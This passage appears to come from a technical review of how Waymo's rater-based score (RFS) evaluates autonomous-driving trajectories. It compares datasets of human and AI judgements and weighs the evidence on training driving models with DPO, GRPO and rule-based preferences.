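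If the best trajectory has a rating of 10 and an initial speed of 11 m/s, and the model's car is 6 metres too far ahead at 3 seconds, then Δ_long / τ_long is 6 / 4 = 1.5, E is 0.5, and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. If the car is back within the limits at 5 seconds, it scores 10 there, and RFS is the average of the two scores, 6.6. An error of 4 metres at 3 seconds has no penalty, but the penalty then rises steeply, and an error of 5.6 metres reduces a 10 to about 4.

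Published definitions of RFS can give different scores for the same drive. *NTR* (2026), which describes a driving model tested on this dataset, applies the floor of 4 at each check before averaging, so the drive above would get 7.0. Waymo's web page also uses the score of the closest rated trajectory instead of the highest contribution. For example, one trajectory might be rated 10 and another, 6 metres further ahead, rated 5. If the model's car is 4 metres beyond the first at the 3-second check, it is inside both trust regions and scores 10 by the paper's formula but 5 by the web page's. RFS values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same definition.

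The trust regions also limit what the score can measure. At 11 m/s, a 1-second gap to a lorry is 11 metres and a 2-second gap is 22. If the rated trajectory keeps a 1.5-second gap, a car following at either distance gets full marks at the 5-second check. The score can't distinguish the hurried passenger's ride from the cautious one's at that point, although it might at the 3-second check.

Sideways errors can be more serious. If the best-rated trajectory passes a parked van with 40 centimetres to spare, a model that plans to pass 50 centimetres closer would hit the van. That error is still inside the trust region at any speed.

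### How well the score tracks good driving

Xu and colleagues first scored four versions of one model, each with an extra feature that should help in rare situations. RFS rose from 7.14 to 7.22 after training on WOD-E2E, to 7.30 with more cameras, and to 7.39 when the model could sample several trajectories before answering. This is the order one would hope for, but the gains are small, and the researchers don't report whether ADE would rank the versions the same way.

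They also plotted both measures for 19 models that other teams had submitted, and found that a good ADE correlated only mildly with a good RFS. A model called WayNet had one of the best ADEs, at 2.8, but a much lower RFS than most. HMVLM had a worse ADE than many but one of the highest RFSs. These results show that the two measures differ, but they don't show which is better.

A simulator test provides more direct evidence. Xu and colleagues made a simulated car follow trajectories that had RFS scores, while the other road users reacted to it. They scored each drive on collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way, progress and similar measures. The trajectory with the best RFS was the best by these closed-loop measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the trajectory with the best ADE. If each scene offered the three rated trajectories, a random choice would pick the best one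 33% of the time.

The trajectory closest to the recorded drive, by the usual ADE measure, was rated best in only about half of the cases, so the ratings contained information about good driving that the recording alone didn't. This is probably the best evidence for rating trajectories in rare situations instead of just copying what the car did.

However, the simulated car followed one trajectory without replanning, so small errors could not build up as they do when a model drives. The formula is meant to score trajectories that nobody has rated. If the options in the test were the rated trajectories, the test checked the raters' scores more than the formula, because a rated trajectory is always at the centre of its own trust region.

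The choice of closed-loop measures is also somewhat circular. Xu and colleagues want human ratings because automatic measures work badly in rare situations. An automatic measure can't easily count collisions with a flock of birds, and it penalises a car for leaving the road even if that was the only way to avoid a crash. The raters may therefore have been right in some of the 18% of cases where RFS disagreed with the simulator. None of the measures Xu and colleagues list shows whether a passenger would have liked the ride.

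### Other researchers look at the same scenes

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested RFS with new judgements. They used 151 of the 479 validation scenes, leaving out those with an obviously uncertain future, a recorded drive at constant speed, or serious camera errors. Annotators saw the recorded drive next to a model's plan and judged whether the plan introduced any unsafe driving that the recorded drive didn't, with "not sure" as an option. The team then sorted the confirmed problems into 32 types taken from California's official driver handbook, using AI agents to propose and check explanations.

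| Model | ADE over 5 seconds | Plans with any added problem | Plans with an added collision risk | Plans with added low-quality driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% | 33% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% | 28% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% | 29% |

The model closest to the reference had the most problems, and the one farthest from it had the fewest. Even among the plans with the highest RFS, 40% had an added problem. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the small number of rated trajectories and noise in the scores. In one of their examples, none of the three rated trajectories resembles what the recorded car did, so a model that drove the same way as that car would score poorly.

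The 40% of highly rated plans with problems may include some that weren't dangerous. The team asked annotators to be conservative and to include risks that might only develop later, and low-quality driving was the most common type of problem. The number of plans is also small. If the ten RFS groups were about the same size, the top group held around 15 plans per model, and 40% of that is six.

Sun and colleagues also argue that, under a good measure, the same scenes should be difficult for different models. Poutine and RAP shared 25% of their worst scenes by RFS, 56% by ADE and 73% by the new judgements. For RFS and ADE, the worst scenes were the worst tenth, but for the new judgements they were all the scenes with a problem, which was more than half of the total. Two random selections of that larger size would share about 40% of their scenes, while two random tenths would share about 5%.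 The 73% is therefore weaker evidence for the new judgements than it appears. RFS and ADE can be compared fairly, though, and the lower overlap for RFS counts against it.

This test uses the recorded drive as its standard of good driving. Sun and colleagues call it the expert trajectory and conclude that there is a large gap between AI planners and human driving. But Waymo's own software may have been driving in some of the recordings. The judgements also can't show that a model drove better than the recording.

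### Agreement between raters

Two raters could give the same trajectory different scores, and Xu and colleagues don't report how often this happens. The nearest substitute comes from Sun and colleagues, who had five people judge Poutine's plans. The three who were researchers on the project gave consistent answers, with an overlap of 79% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. Kappa compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

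κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

It is 0 if people agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. The two figures are consistent if 79% is the share of scenes in which all three gave the same answer. Any two of them would then have agreed in about 86% of scenes, compared with about 52% by chance.

The other two people were less consistent. Sun and colleagues found that these two struggled to imagine the car's motion from a line drawn on a camera image, so they had trouble anticipating danger. This is plausible and suggests that untrained people can't simply replace trained raters in this task. But the three researchers had also worked on the project that defined the question, so part of their agreement may come from shared ideas about what counts as a threat, which the other two had no reason to hold.

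The same doubt would apply to high agreement among Waymo's raters. Such agreement would show that they apply the rubric in the same way, which is useful for testing models. Adding more raters wouldn't show whether people outside the company would choose the same rubric. Scores from 0 to 10 also leave more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no question, so the kappa of 0.71 may overstate agreement on RFS.

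### What the raters see

The rating tool lets raters move forward through the recording and see where each road user went. This makes it much easier to tell whether a trajectory would have caused a collision, but the car has to decide without that knowledge. If a trajectory swerves around the box into a lane that the car couldn't see properly, and the recording shows that the lane stayed empty, the rater may give it a 10 even though it was reckless.

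The other road users also stay on their recorded paths, so the rater has to guess how they would have reacted to each trajectory.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggested collecting judgements of outcomes and decisions separately. Waymo's score combines them, since it covers both collisions, which are outcomes, and slow reactions, which are mostly faults in the decision. Even reaction time is hard to judge fairly in hindsight, because a rater who has watched the box fall knows where to look.

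The choice of the critical moment may also cause a problem. Xu and colleagues have raters mark a moment when the car has already begun to act, to avoid bias from its earlier motion. But models also receive the car's speed and position over the previous 4 seconds. If the car has just started braking, a model could score well by continuing to brake, without detecting the box. De Haan and colleagues found the same kind of misleading cue in imitation learning.

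Raters also choose only among trajectories that a model generated and a program shortlisted. If the best response to the box isn't among the dozen or so options, it goes unrated, and another model that produces it may receive only the floor score of 4. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the rated trajectories either stay in the lane or change lanes. A model that drives between them at high speed gets a 4, which is probably deserved, but the formula would also give a 4 to a clever solution in an unrated area.

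Finally, the rubric covers little about comfort beyond needless or sudden braking. It has no criteria for how hard the car corners or whether the ride feels relaxed. A nervous passenger might be grateful if the car stopped well short of the box, but the rubric deducts 2 points for that. Many participants in the simulator studies wanted the car to drive more cautiously than they do, but in cases like this the rubric could make a model less cautious.

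### What the labels cost

*DriveCritic* calls Waymo's annotation costly and hard to scale. Xu and colleagues don't report how much time or money each label takes, so these estimates are rough. If raters labelled one moment in each validation and test segment, they labelled 1,984 moments. If all four steps took 15 minutes per moment, which is a guess, the labelling would have taken about 500 hours. Reviewers also had to look through the search results. If they kept 30% of the segments, as in the case study, they reviewed about 13,400 to get 4,021. At a minute each, that would add about 220 hours.

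Five hundred hours is little compared with the driving needed to find the situations. Driving 6.4 million miles takes about 510,000 hours at the average speed in the recordings that Baniodeh and colleagues used. Waymo's cars would have driven many of those miles anyway, but a research group without a fleet couldn't have collected these ratings, however little each label cost. Rating trajectories in rare situations therefore still requires large driving logs.

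AI models could reduce labelling time if they agreed with people. Sun and colleagues found that two general-purpose models did little better than guessing at detecting added problems, with 50% and 55% accuracy. After training on the team's labels, models of the same size or smaller reached 79% to 83%, but on a small test set. *DriveCritic* reports that GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 55% of its trajectory pairs when given a general instruction. With instructions based on the annotator's guideline, GPT-5 reached 82% on one type of pair. In both projects, the models became useful only after people had explained or demonstrated how they judged.

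### Other judged datasets of 2025 and 2026

*DriveCritic* contains 5,730 pairs, each consisting of a recorded human drive and an artificial alternative. The team selected scenes in which a widely used automatic measure gave the human a low score, either for straying from the centre of the lane or for making little progress. *DriveCritic* reports that its main author alone judged all 1,166 test pairs and discarded those that were too ambiguous, although *DriveJudge* describes the labelling differently. For the 4,564 training pairs, the team assumed that the human drive was better or used GPT-5's answer, so only about a fifth of the labels are direct human judgements.

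These judgements are still interesting because they compare demonstrations with ratings directly. The annotator preferred the recorded human drive in 91.7% of pairs where the choice was between keeping to the lane and making progress, but in 60.4% of those that differed only in progress. So when comparing slow human drives with faster alternatives, this one expert thought the human had been too slow about two times in five.

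Overall, the annotator chose the human drive in 78% of the test pairs. The judging model trained on this dataset agreed with the annotator in 76%, so always choosing the human drive would have done slightly better. The comparison is a little unfair because the model didn't know which drive was human. But the result suggests that in scenes like these, a recording of a competent driver is a good guide to what an expert will prefer. *DriveJudge* later removed more ambiguous pairs and kept 862, so agreement measured on its version should be higher.

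Huang and colleagues cover many more rare situations, using 20,000 clips from the company Motional. Gemini labelled alternative actions, such as braking or changing lanes, as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. Two experts then checked each label, one after the other. Before corrections, people agreed with 76% of Gemini's labels. The team admits that hindsight may have affected the annotations, since Gemini had access to the recording of what happened next when it explained the car's decisions.

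However, Huang and colleagues score a model's plan against the recorded drive. A plan must first avoid collisions and stay on the road. After that, similarity to the recording counts for 50% of the score, progress for 30% and comfort for 20%. They give similarity the largest weight because they consider the recording the most informative reference available in unusual situations. Waymo's researchers decided that a single recording wasn't enough for such situations.

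Two smaller studies collect people's judgements without a scoring rubric like Waymo's. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), 21 people compared pairs of simple bird's-eye animations in seven scenarios. The researchers encouraged them to use their own judgement, and wanted to know whether an automatic ranking looked reasonable to them. The study collected at most 147 answers, and the participants didn't feel the car move.

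*PersonaDrive* (Lee et al., 2026) comes closest to the question of taste. Lee et al. generated trajectories for imaginary passengers who differ in how urgent the trip is and how much they care about comfort, and 21 people rated how well each trajectory suited its passenger. A hurried passenger and a cautious one can both get a good ride on this scale, which isn't possible with Waymo's single score. But the raters judged what somebody else would want, so the study can't show whether a real passenger in a hurry would enjoy the ride.

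## Training driving models on demonstrations, on ratings and on both

Engineers can use raters' scores to train a driving model as well as to test it. Most such models already imitate driving logs, so the practical question is how much ratings add. *VL-DPO*, by Zhefan Xu and colleagues, compares several ways of using ratings, all starting from the same model. That model was pretrained by imitation on a large internal dataset and produces 12 possible trajectories for the next 5 seconds of each scene. The team then trained it further on Waymo's dataset of rare situations.

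| Further training | RFS | ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 |
| DPO on an AI model's choices | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Copying the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Copying, plus DPO on human ratings | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Copying, plus DPO on the AI model's choices | 8.16 | 2.88 |

RFS here is calculated for the trajectory in the middle of the 12. ADE is the distance from the trajectory that raters scored highest, not from the logged drive, so both columns depend on human ratings.

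The team calls the copying step imitation learning, and it helped far more than DPO alone. It isn't a clean test of demonstrations, though, because a motion-prediction model generated the options that Waymo's raters scored, so perhaps nobody ever drove the trajectory being copied. Copying the top-rated option is a simple way to learn from ratings that ignores the other options. To test demonstrations, the team would have had to copy the logged drives from the same scenes, which they don't report doing. Part of the 0.55 gain may also come from practice with rare situations, which the logs could have provided too.

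Other researchers would find this step hard to repeat. Waymo has published ratings only for the 479 validation segments, but the team fine-tuned on the 2,037 training segments and tested on ratings held out from training. Most of the team work at Waymo, so they presumably had access to unpublished ratings.

DPO alone raised RFS slightly but made ADE worse by almost 0.7 metres. It may again have shifted probability to trajectories outside the comparison. Training the model to copy a good trajectory at the same time limits this problem, because it also makes that trajectory more probable.

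### An AI model as the rater

The AI judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the team did not train for the task. For each scene, Gemini received a wide view from the front cameras, the same view at four earlier moments, the car's speed and route, and 12 bird's-eye pictures with one candidate trajectory each. Following the prompt, Gemini described the road, picked out the important objects, predicted their movements, listed the risks and recommended a manoeuvre before it chose a trajectory. Unlike Waymo's human raters, Gemini had to judge each trajectory without hindsight.

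Zhefan Xu and colleagues checked these choices against the human ratings before using them for training. Their figures for the pretrained model allow four ways of picking one of its 12 trajectories to be compared:

| Trajectory picked | RFS |
|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 7.08 |
| The one the model considers most likely | 7.23 |
| The one in the middle | 7.29 |
| Gemini's choice | 7.30 |

Gemini scored hardly better on RFS than a rule that always takes the middle trajectory. Its ADE was better, at 2.95 metres compared with 3.19 for the most likely trajectory. The team explains that RFS stops rising once a trajectory is close enough to a rated one, while ADE continues to fall.

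Gemini's choices were therefore surprisingly useful in training. DPO might have helped mostly by making the model concentrate on its typical plans. The team could have tested this without any ratings by running DPO with the middle trajectory as the preferred one, but they report no such comparison.

The paper attributes the AI judge's better result to the amount of feedback. Gemini chooses one of 12 options per scene, which gives 11 pairs, while three human-rated trajectories give at most three pairs, and the human ratings may be noisy. But the number of pairs exaggerates the difference, because one choice among 12 options can carry only about one bit more information than a ranking of three.

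Two other differences between the human ratings and Gemini's choices may matter more. First, the copying step had already used the raters' favourite trajectory, so DPO on human ratings added only the information that two other trajectories were worse, while Gemini's choices were new information. Second, Gemini chose between trajectories that the model itself had produced. Training a model to avoid something it would almost never do, such as passing a parked van on the wrong side, changes little about how it drives.

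The AI judge's advantage may also be chance, since it is only 0.15 points on 479 scenes and is reported without error margins. If RFS is a plain average, moving twelve scenes from the minimum score of 4 to a 10 would produce all of it. The model trained on human ratings did better on ADE, because its trajectories were closer to the raters' favourites. The experiment therefore shows that an AI judge can be a useful substitute for human raters, but not that it understands driving better than trained people do.

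The scores also don't show whether passengers would like how the final model drives. In one of the team's examples, a jaywalking pedestrian has almost finished crossing. The earlier models hold back, while the final model goes sooner, which the team describes as more efficient and human-like. A nervous passenger might prefer to wait, but Waymo's rubric doesn't reward that kind of caution.

The team also used Gemini to recommend a manoeuvre, such as a left turn or a lane change, rather than to judge trajectories. Giving the model this recommendation as an extra input raised RFS to 8.06 and cut ADE to 2.72. But the car would then need Gemini's recommendations while driving, whereas DPO uses Gemini only during training.

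### Using the rating as a reward

Instead of turning ratings into pairs, an engineer can reward the model directly for a high RFS. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, did this with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each scene, the model generates a group of trajectories and each one receives a reward r. Training makes a trajectory more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative:

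advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If the model generates four responses to a box on the road, with rewards of 10, 8, 6 and 4, the average is 7 and the standard deviation is 2.24. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Rewards of 8, 7, 6 and 5 would give the same advantages, so a rater's general strictness matters less than it would if the engineer averaged scores across scenes. Training also includes a penalty for changing the model too much from its starting point.

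Poutine is a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. It first learned from 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours from Waymo's training segments. It learned to produce both trajectories and short explanations of what the car did. A larger AI model had written these explanations after seeing the recorded trajectories. The team then applied GRPO, using the 479 rated moments that Waymo had published.

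Training on the ratings with GRPO raised Poutine's score on Waymo's test set by 0.08 points, from 7.91 to 7.99. Parts of the earlier training made a larger difference on the validation set, where the model scored 8.12 with everything included, 7.95 without the Japanese driving and 7.94 without the explanations. A version trained only on the Japanese driving, with none of Waymo's data, scored 7.74, even though Japan drives on the left.

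The logged drives themselves scored 8.13 on the validation set, so when Poutine had only imitated logs, it was already almost as good, by RFS, as the driving it imitated. It also came close to the 8.16 of the best model in *VL-DPO*, though Zhefan Xu and colleagues warn that their scores aren't comparable with those of outside teams, because their model had different pretraining data and extra inputs, such as maps. Since perfect copying would score 8.13, a model probably needs another signal to do much better, and ratings are an obvious candidate.

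Runsheng Xu and colleagues, who built Waymo's dataset, compare Poutine with AutoVLA (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025). AutoVLA also learned from logs first and then through GRPO, but on Waymo's data it was rewarded for a low ADE instead of a high RFS. HMVLM, a third model of the same general type, had no reward stage.

| | AutoVLA | HMVLM | Poutine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving logs | Waymo, nuPlan and nuScenes | Waymo | Waymo and CoVLA (Japan) |
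| Reward in GRPO | Low ADE | – | High RFS |
| RFS on the test set | 7.556 | 7.736 | 7.986 |

Runsheng Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward is the main reason Poutine gained more from GRPO than AutoVLA did. This is plausible, since models with a good ADE often don't get a good RFS. But the reward can't explain most of the difference between the final scores. Before GRPO, Poutine's score was already 0.35 points above AutoVLA's final score, so GRPO accounts for less than a fifth of the final 0.43-point gap. HMVLM, which was trained without a reward, also beat AutoVLA.

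The models differ in several other ways:

- They learned from different logs, and the Japanese driving alone was worth more to Poutine than the ratings.
- Their developers used different prompts and different methods to produce the explanations.
- AutoVLA builds a trajectory from a list of 2,048 short movements, while Poutine writes out the car's future positions as text.
- AutoVLA's developers also penalised long reasoning during GRPO, so its reward had more than one aim.

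Isolating the effect of the reward would require training the same model twice, changing only the reward. Poutine won Waymo's 2025 competition with the highest score, 7.986. That was still the leading score in August 2025, but later submissions may have beaten it.

### Making comparisons out of demonstrations

Ratings are scarce, so Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, used plentiful driving logs to produce comparisons without raters. They worked on a model that simulates traffic with up to 128 road users, so they aimed for realistic driving rather than good driving.

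The pretrained model generated 64 versions of the next few seconds of each recorded scene. A program ranked them by how closely they resembled what really happened. The 16 closest became preferred examples and the 16 farthest became rejected ones, which gave 16 pairs per scene. Tian and Goel trained the model on these pairs with a loss similar to DPO's.

The ranking depends on how the program measures resemblance. It describes each road user at each moment by five features: collisions, distance to the road edge, clearance to others, effort in steering and accelerating, and speed. It then matches the moments of the simulated drive to the moments of the recorded one as cheaply as possible:

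distance = minimum over all matchings of Σ μ(t, t′) × c(t, t′)

Here c(t, t′) is the difference in features between simulated moment t and recorded moment t′, and μ(t, t′) is how much of t the program matches to t′. Suppose the recorded car braked behind the lorry after 2 seconds and the simulated car brakes in the same way after 2.5. ADE includes the difference in position at every moment in between, but the program matches the two braking phases to each other, so the distance stays small.

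| Further training | Realism (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.721 |
| Comparisons ranked by ADE | 0.714 |
| Copying the 32 closest simulations | 0.723 |
| Treating the recording as better than every simulation | 0.720 |
| Comparisons ranked by the matching distance | 0.739 |

The comparisons worked better than copying because they also showed the model what to avoid. When it only copied the closest simulations, the poor ones became more probable too. Always preferring the recording failed for another reason. In a separate test, a program that learned to distinguish recordings from simulations relied heavily on smoothness, the same kind of misleading cue that causes trouble in ordinary imitation. It gave a smooth simulation in which cars were stuck on the road an 88% chance of being preferred, and a zigzagging but more humanlike one only 19%.

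Tian and Goel estimate that one person would have needed about 633 days to make all their comparisons. They had five people compare 500 pairs and found that each comparison took 0.7 seconds with one road user and 42 seconds with 80. Their method avoids that work but still needs human judgement, because someone chose the features and gave collisions ten times the weight of speed. When they ranked by comfort features alone, realism fell to 0.705.

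The realism measure uses the same features, which makes it a favourable test. Most of the gain came from better compliance with the map, and the realism of the movements hardly changed. The comparisons also can't contain a preference that the logs lack, such as a driver's wish for a longer gap to the car ahead when riding as a passenger. They do add a judgement of whole drives, including errors that build up, whereas the original training only taught the model to predict each next step after a correct history.

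### Rules as the judge

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, also built comparisons without raters, but they used written safety rules as well as logs. They wanted to penalise dangerous deviations more than harmless ones, which imitation does not do.

Their model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of trajectories taken from human driving. A simulator called NAVSIM gives each trajectory a score:

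PDMS = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

All five measures run from 0 to 1, and a trajectory that scores zero for collisions or for staying on the road gets zero overall. The model first learns from a mixture of this overall score, the PDMS, and closeness to the human drive. For DPO, it then samples several trajectories. The preferred one has the best mixture of PDMS and closeness, and the rejected one is the closest to the human drive among those with a low PDMS. Near a parked van, the pair might be a trajectory that passes safely and one that looks almost the same but clips the van's mirror. Similarity to the human drive can't explain the preference in such a pair, so the comparison teaches the model about safety.

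Shang and colleagues report a PDMS of 90.0 out of 100, compared with 88.1 for the best method that only imitated humans. The recorded human drives scored 94.8. The 1.9-point gain over imitation doesn't measure the effect of DPO alone, because the first training stage already used the simulator's scores. The test also uses the same scoring rules as the training. If those rules undervalue comfort, which makes up a sixth of the weighted average in the PDMS, both the training and the test undervalue it.

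### Labelled examples of a driving style

Despite its title, *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trains on drives that people had labelled as "aggressive", rather than on comparisons. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) decided which situations to look for by using the carmaker Li Auto's records of takeovers in which the driver found the car too aggressive or too conservative. They collected 4,489 clips and used 3,835 of them for training.

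The TrajHF method rewards the model for staying close to the labelled human trajectory, again using GRPO's group averages. The training signal is therefore a demonstration that someone selected for its style. Five professional annotators later compared the models' trajectories without knowing which model had produced each one. In 199 clips where the original model had driven quite differently from the aggressive style, they chose the trajectory that fitted that style better or declared a tie.

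| Further training on the aggressive drives | Judged at least as aggressive as the original model |
|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 65% |
| Reward for closeness | 75% |

These figures make the improvement look larger than it is because ties count as successes, so a model identical to the original would score 100%. After the reward training, the annotators still found the original more aggressive in about a quarter of cases. But the comparison between the two methods is useful, because both learned from the same drives and the reward training worked better.

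It also made the model's trajectories less varied, which would give passengers less choice if an engineer wanted to let them pick one. On the aggressive test drives, the average trajectory's error relative to the human one fell from 1.49 to 1.12, but the error of the best of the model's several trajectories rose from 0.77 to 0.88.

Li and colleagues also report a PDMS of 94.0 on NAVSIM, far above earlier methods. The improvement doesn't appear to come from human feedback, since they left out Li Auto's data for that test. The annotators were asked which trajectory was more aggressive, so their judgements don't show what passengers want. Many participants in simulator studies preferred a ride gentler than their own driving.

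### Whose judgement the results rest on

| Method | What guided the training | What measured the result |
|---|---|---|
| VL-DPO | Raters' favourite trajectories and Gemini's choices | Human ratings, through RFS and ADE |
| Poutine, reward stage | Human ratings, through RFS | Human ratings, through RFS |
| AutoVLA, on Waymo's data | Closeness to a reference trajectory | Human ratings, through RFS |
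| Tian and Goel | Closeness to logs, with hand-chosen features | Realism compared with logs, with the same features |
| DriveDPO | Simulator rules and closeness to logs | The same simulator rules |
| TrajHF | Human drives labelled as aggressive | New judgements by five annotators |

Only TrajHF had people review the trained model's output. The Waymo tests used the RFS formula instead. A model trained on such a formula can learn the raters' preferences, but it can also learn driving that scores well only because of gaps in the formula.

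### Does a higher RFS mean better driving?

RFS uses only a car's position at 3 and 5 seconds. Suppose the best-rated trajectory has a steady speed of 11 metres per second. In another trajectory, the car starts at the same speed, brakes for no reason at 3 m/s² for one second, accelerates at 2 m/s² for the next two, and then holds its speed. It is 3.5 metres behind at 3 seconds and 1.5 metres behind at 5 seconds. Both errors are within the limits, so the second trajectory gets full marks despite the jerky driving.

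Poutine predicts one position per second and fills in the path between them with a smooth curve, so its reward depends directly on only two of the five positions it predicts. The penalty for moving away from the original model probably keeps the other three sensible, but the reward would not correct them if they drifted.

Rowe and colleagues checked for simple memorisation in a separate run by training on only 416 of the rated moments, and RFS also rose on the 63 they had kept back. The gain on Waymo's hidden test set is also evidence against memorisation. These checks show that the model learned something that carries over to new scenes, but they use the same formula, so they can't show whether it learned to exploit the formula.

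Tian and Goel found clear signs of such over-optimisation in their traffic model. Training with an average of half a comparison per scene left the model less realistic than it was before. With more comparisons, the same amount of change in the model gave better results, although too much change still eventually made the results worse. Poutine's 479 scenes are a small set by this standard, which may be a good reason to keep the reward stage short.

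The available evidence on closed-loop driving is indirect. In Waymo's simulator test, the trajectory with the best RFS was usually also the best in closed loop. But those trajectories didn't come from a model trained to raise RFS, and a measure can become unreliable once a model is trained on it. Neither *Poutine* nor *VL-DPO* reports closed-loop tests. Runsheng Xu and colleagues chose open-loop testing for the dataset because simulating realistic camera images would have taken too much computing.

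Sun and colleagues judged that Poutine had the most added problems of their three models, which gives some reason for concern. Their scenes came from the validation set, so if they tested the final version of Poutine, it had already been trained to raise its RFS on those same scenes. Their finding doesn't show that the reward caused the problems, because they didn't compare Poutine before and after the reward stage.

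For that comparison, new raters could look at both versions' plans for each of Waymo's 1,505 test scenes and choose the one they preferred, without knowing which version produced which plan. At a minute per scene, this would take only about 25 hours.
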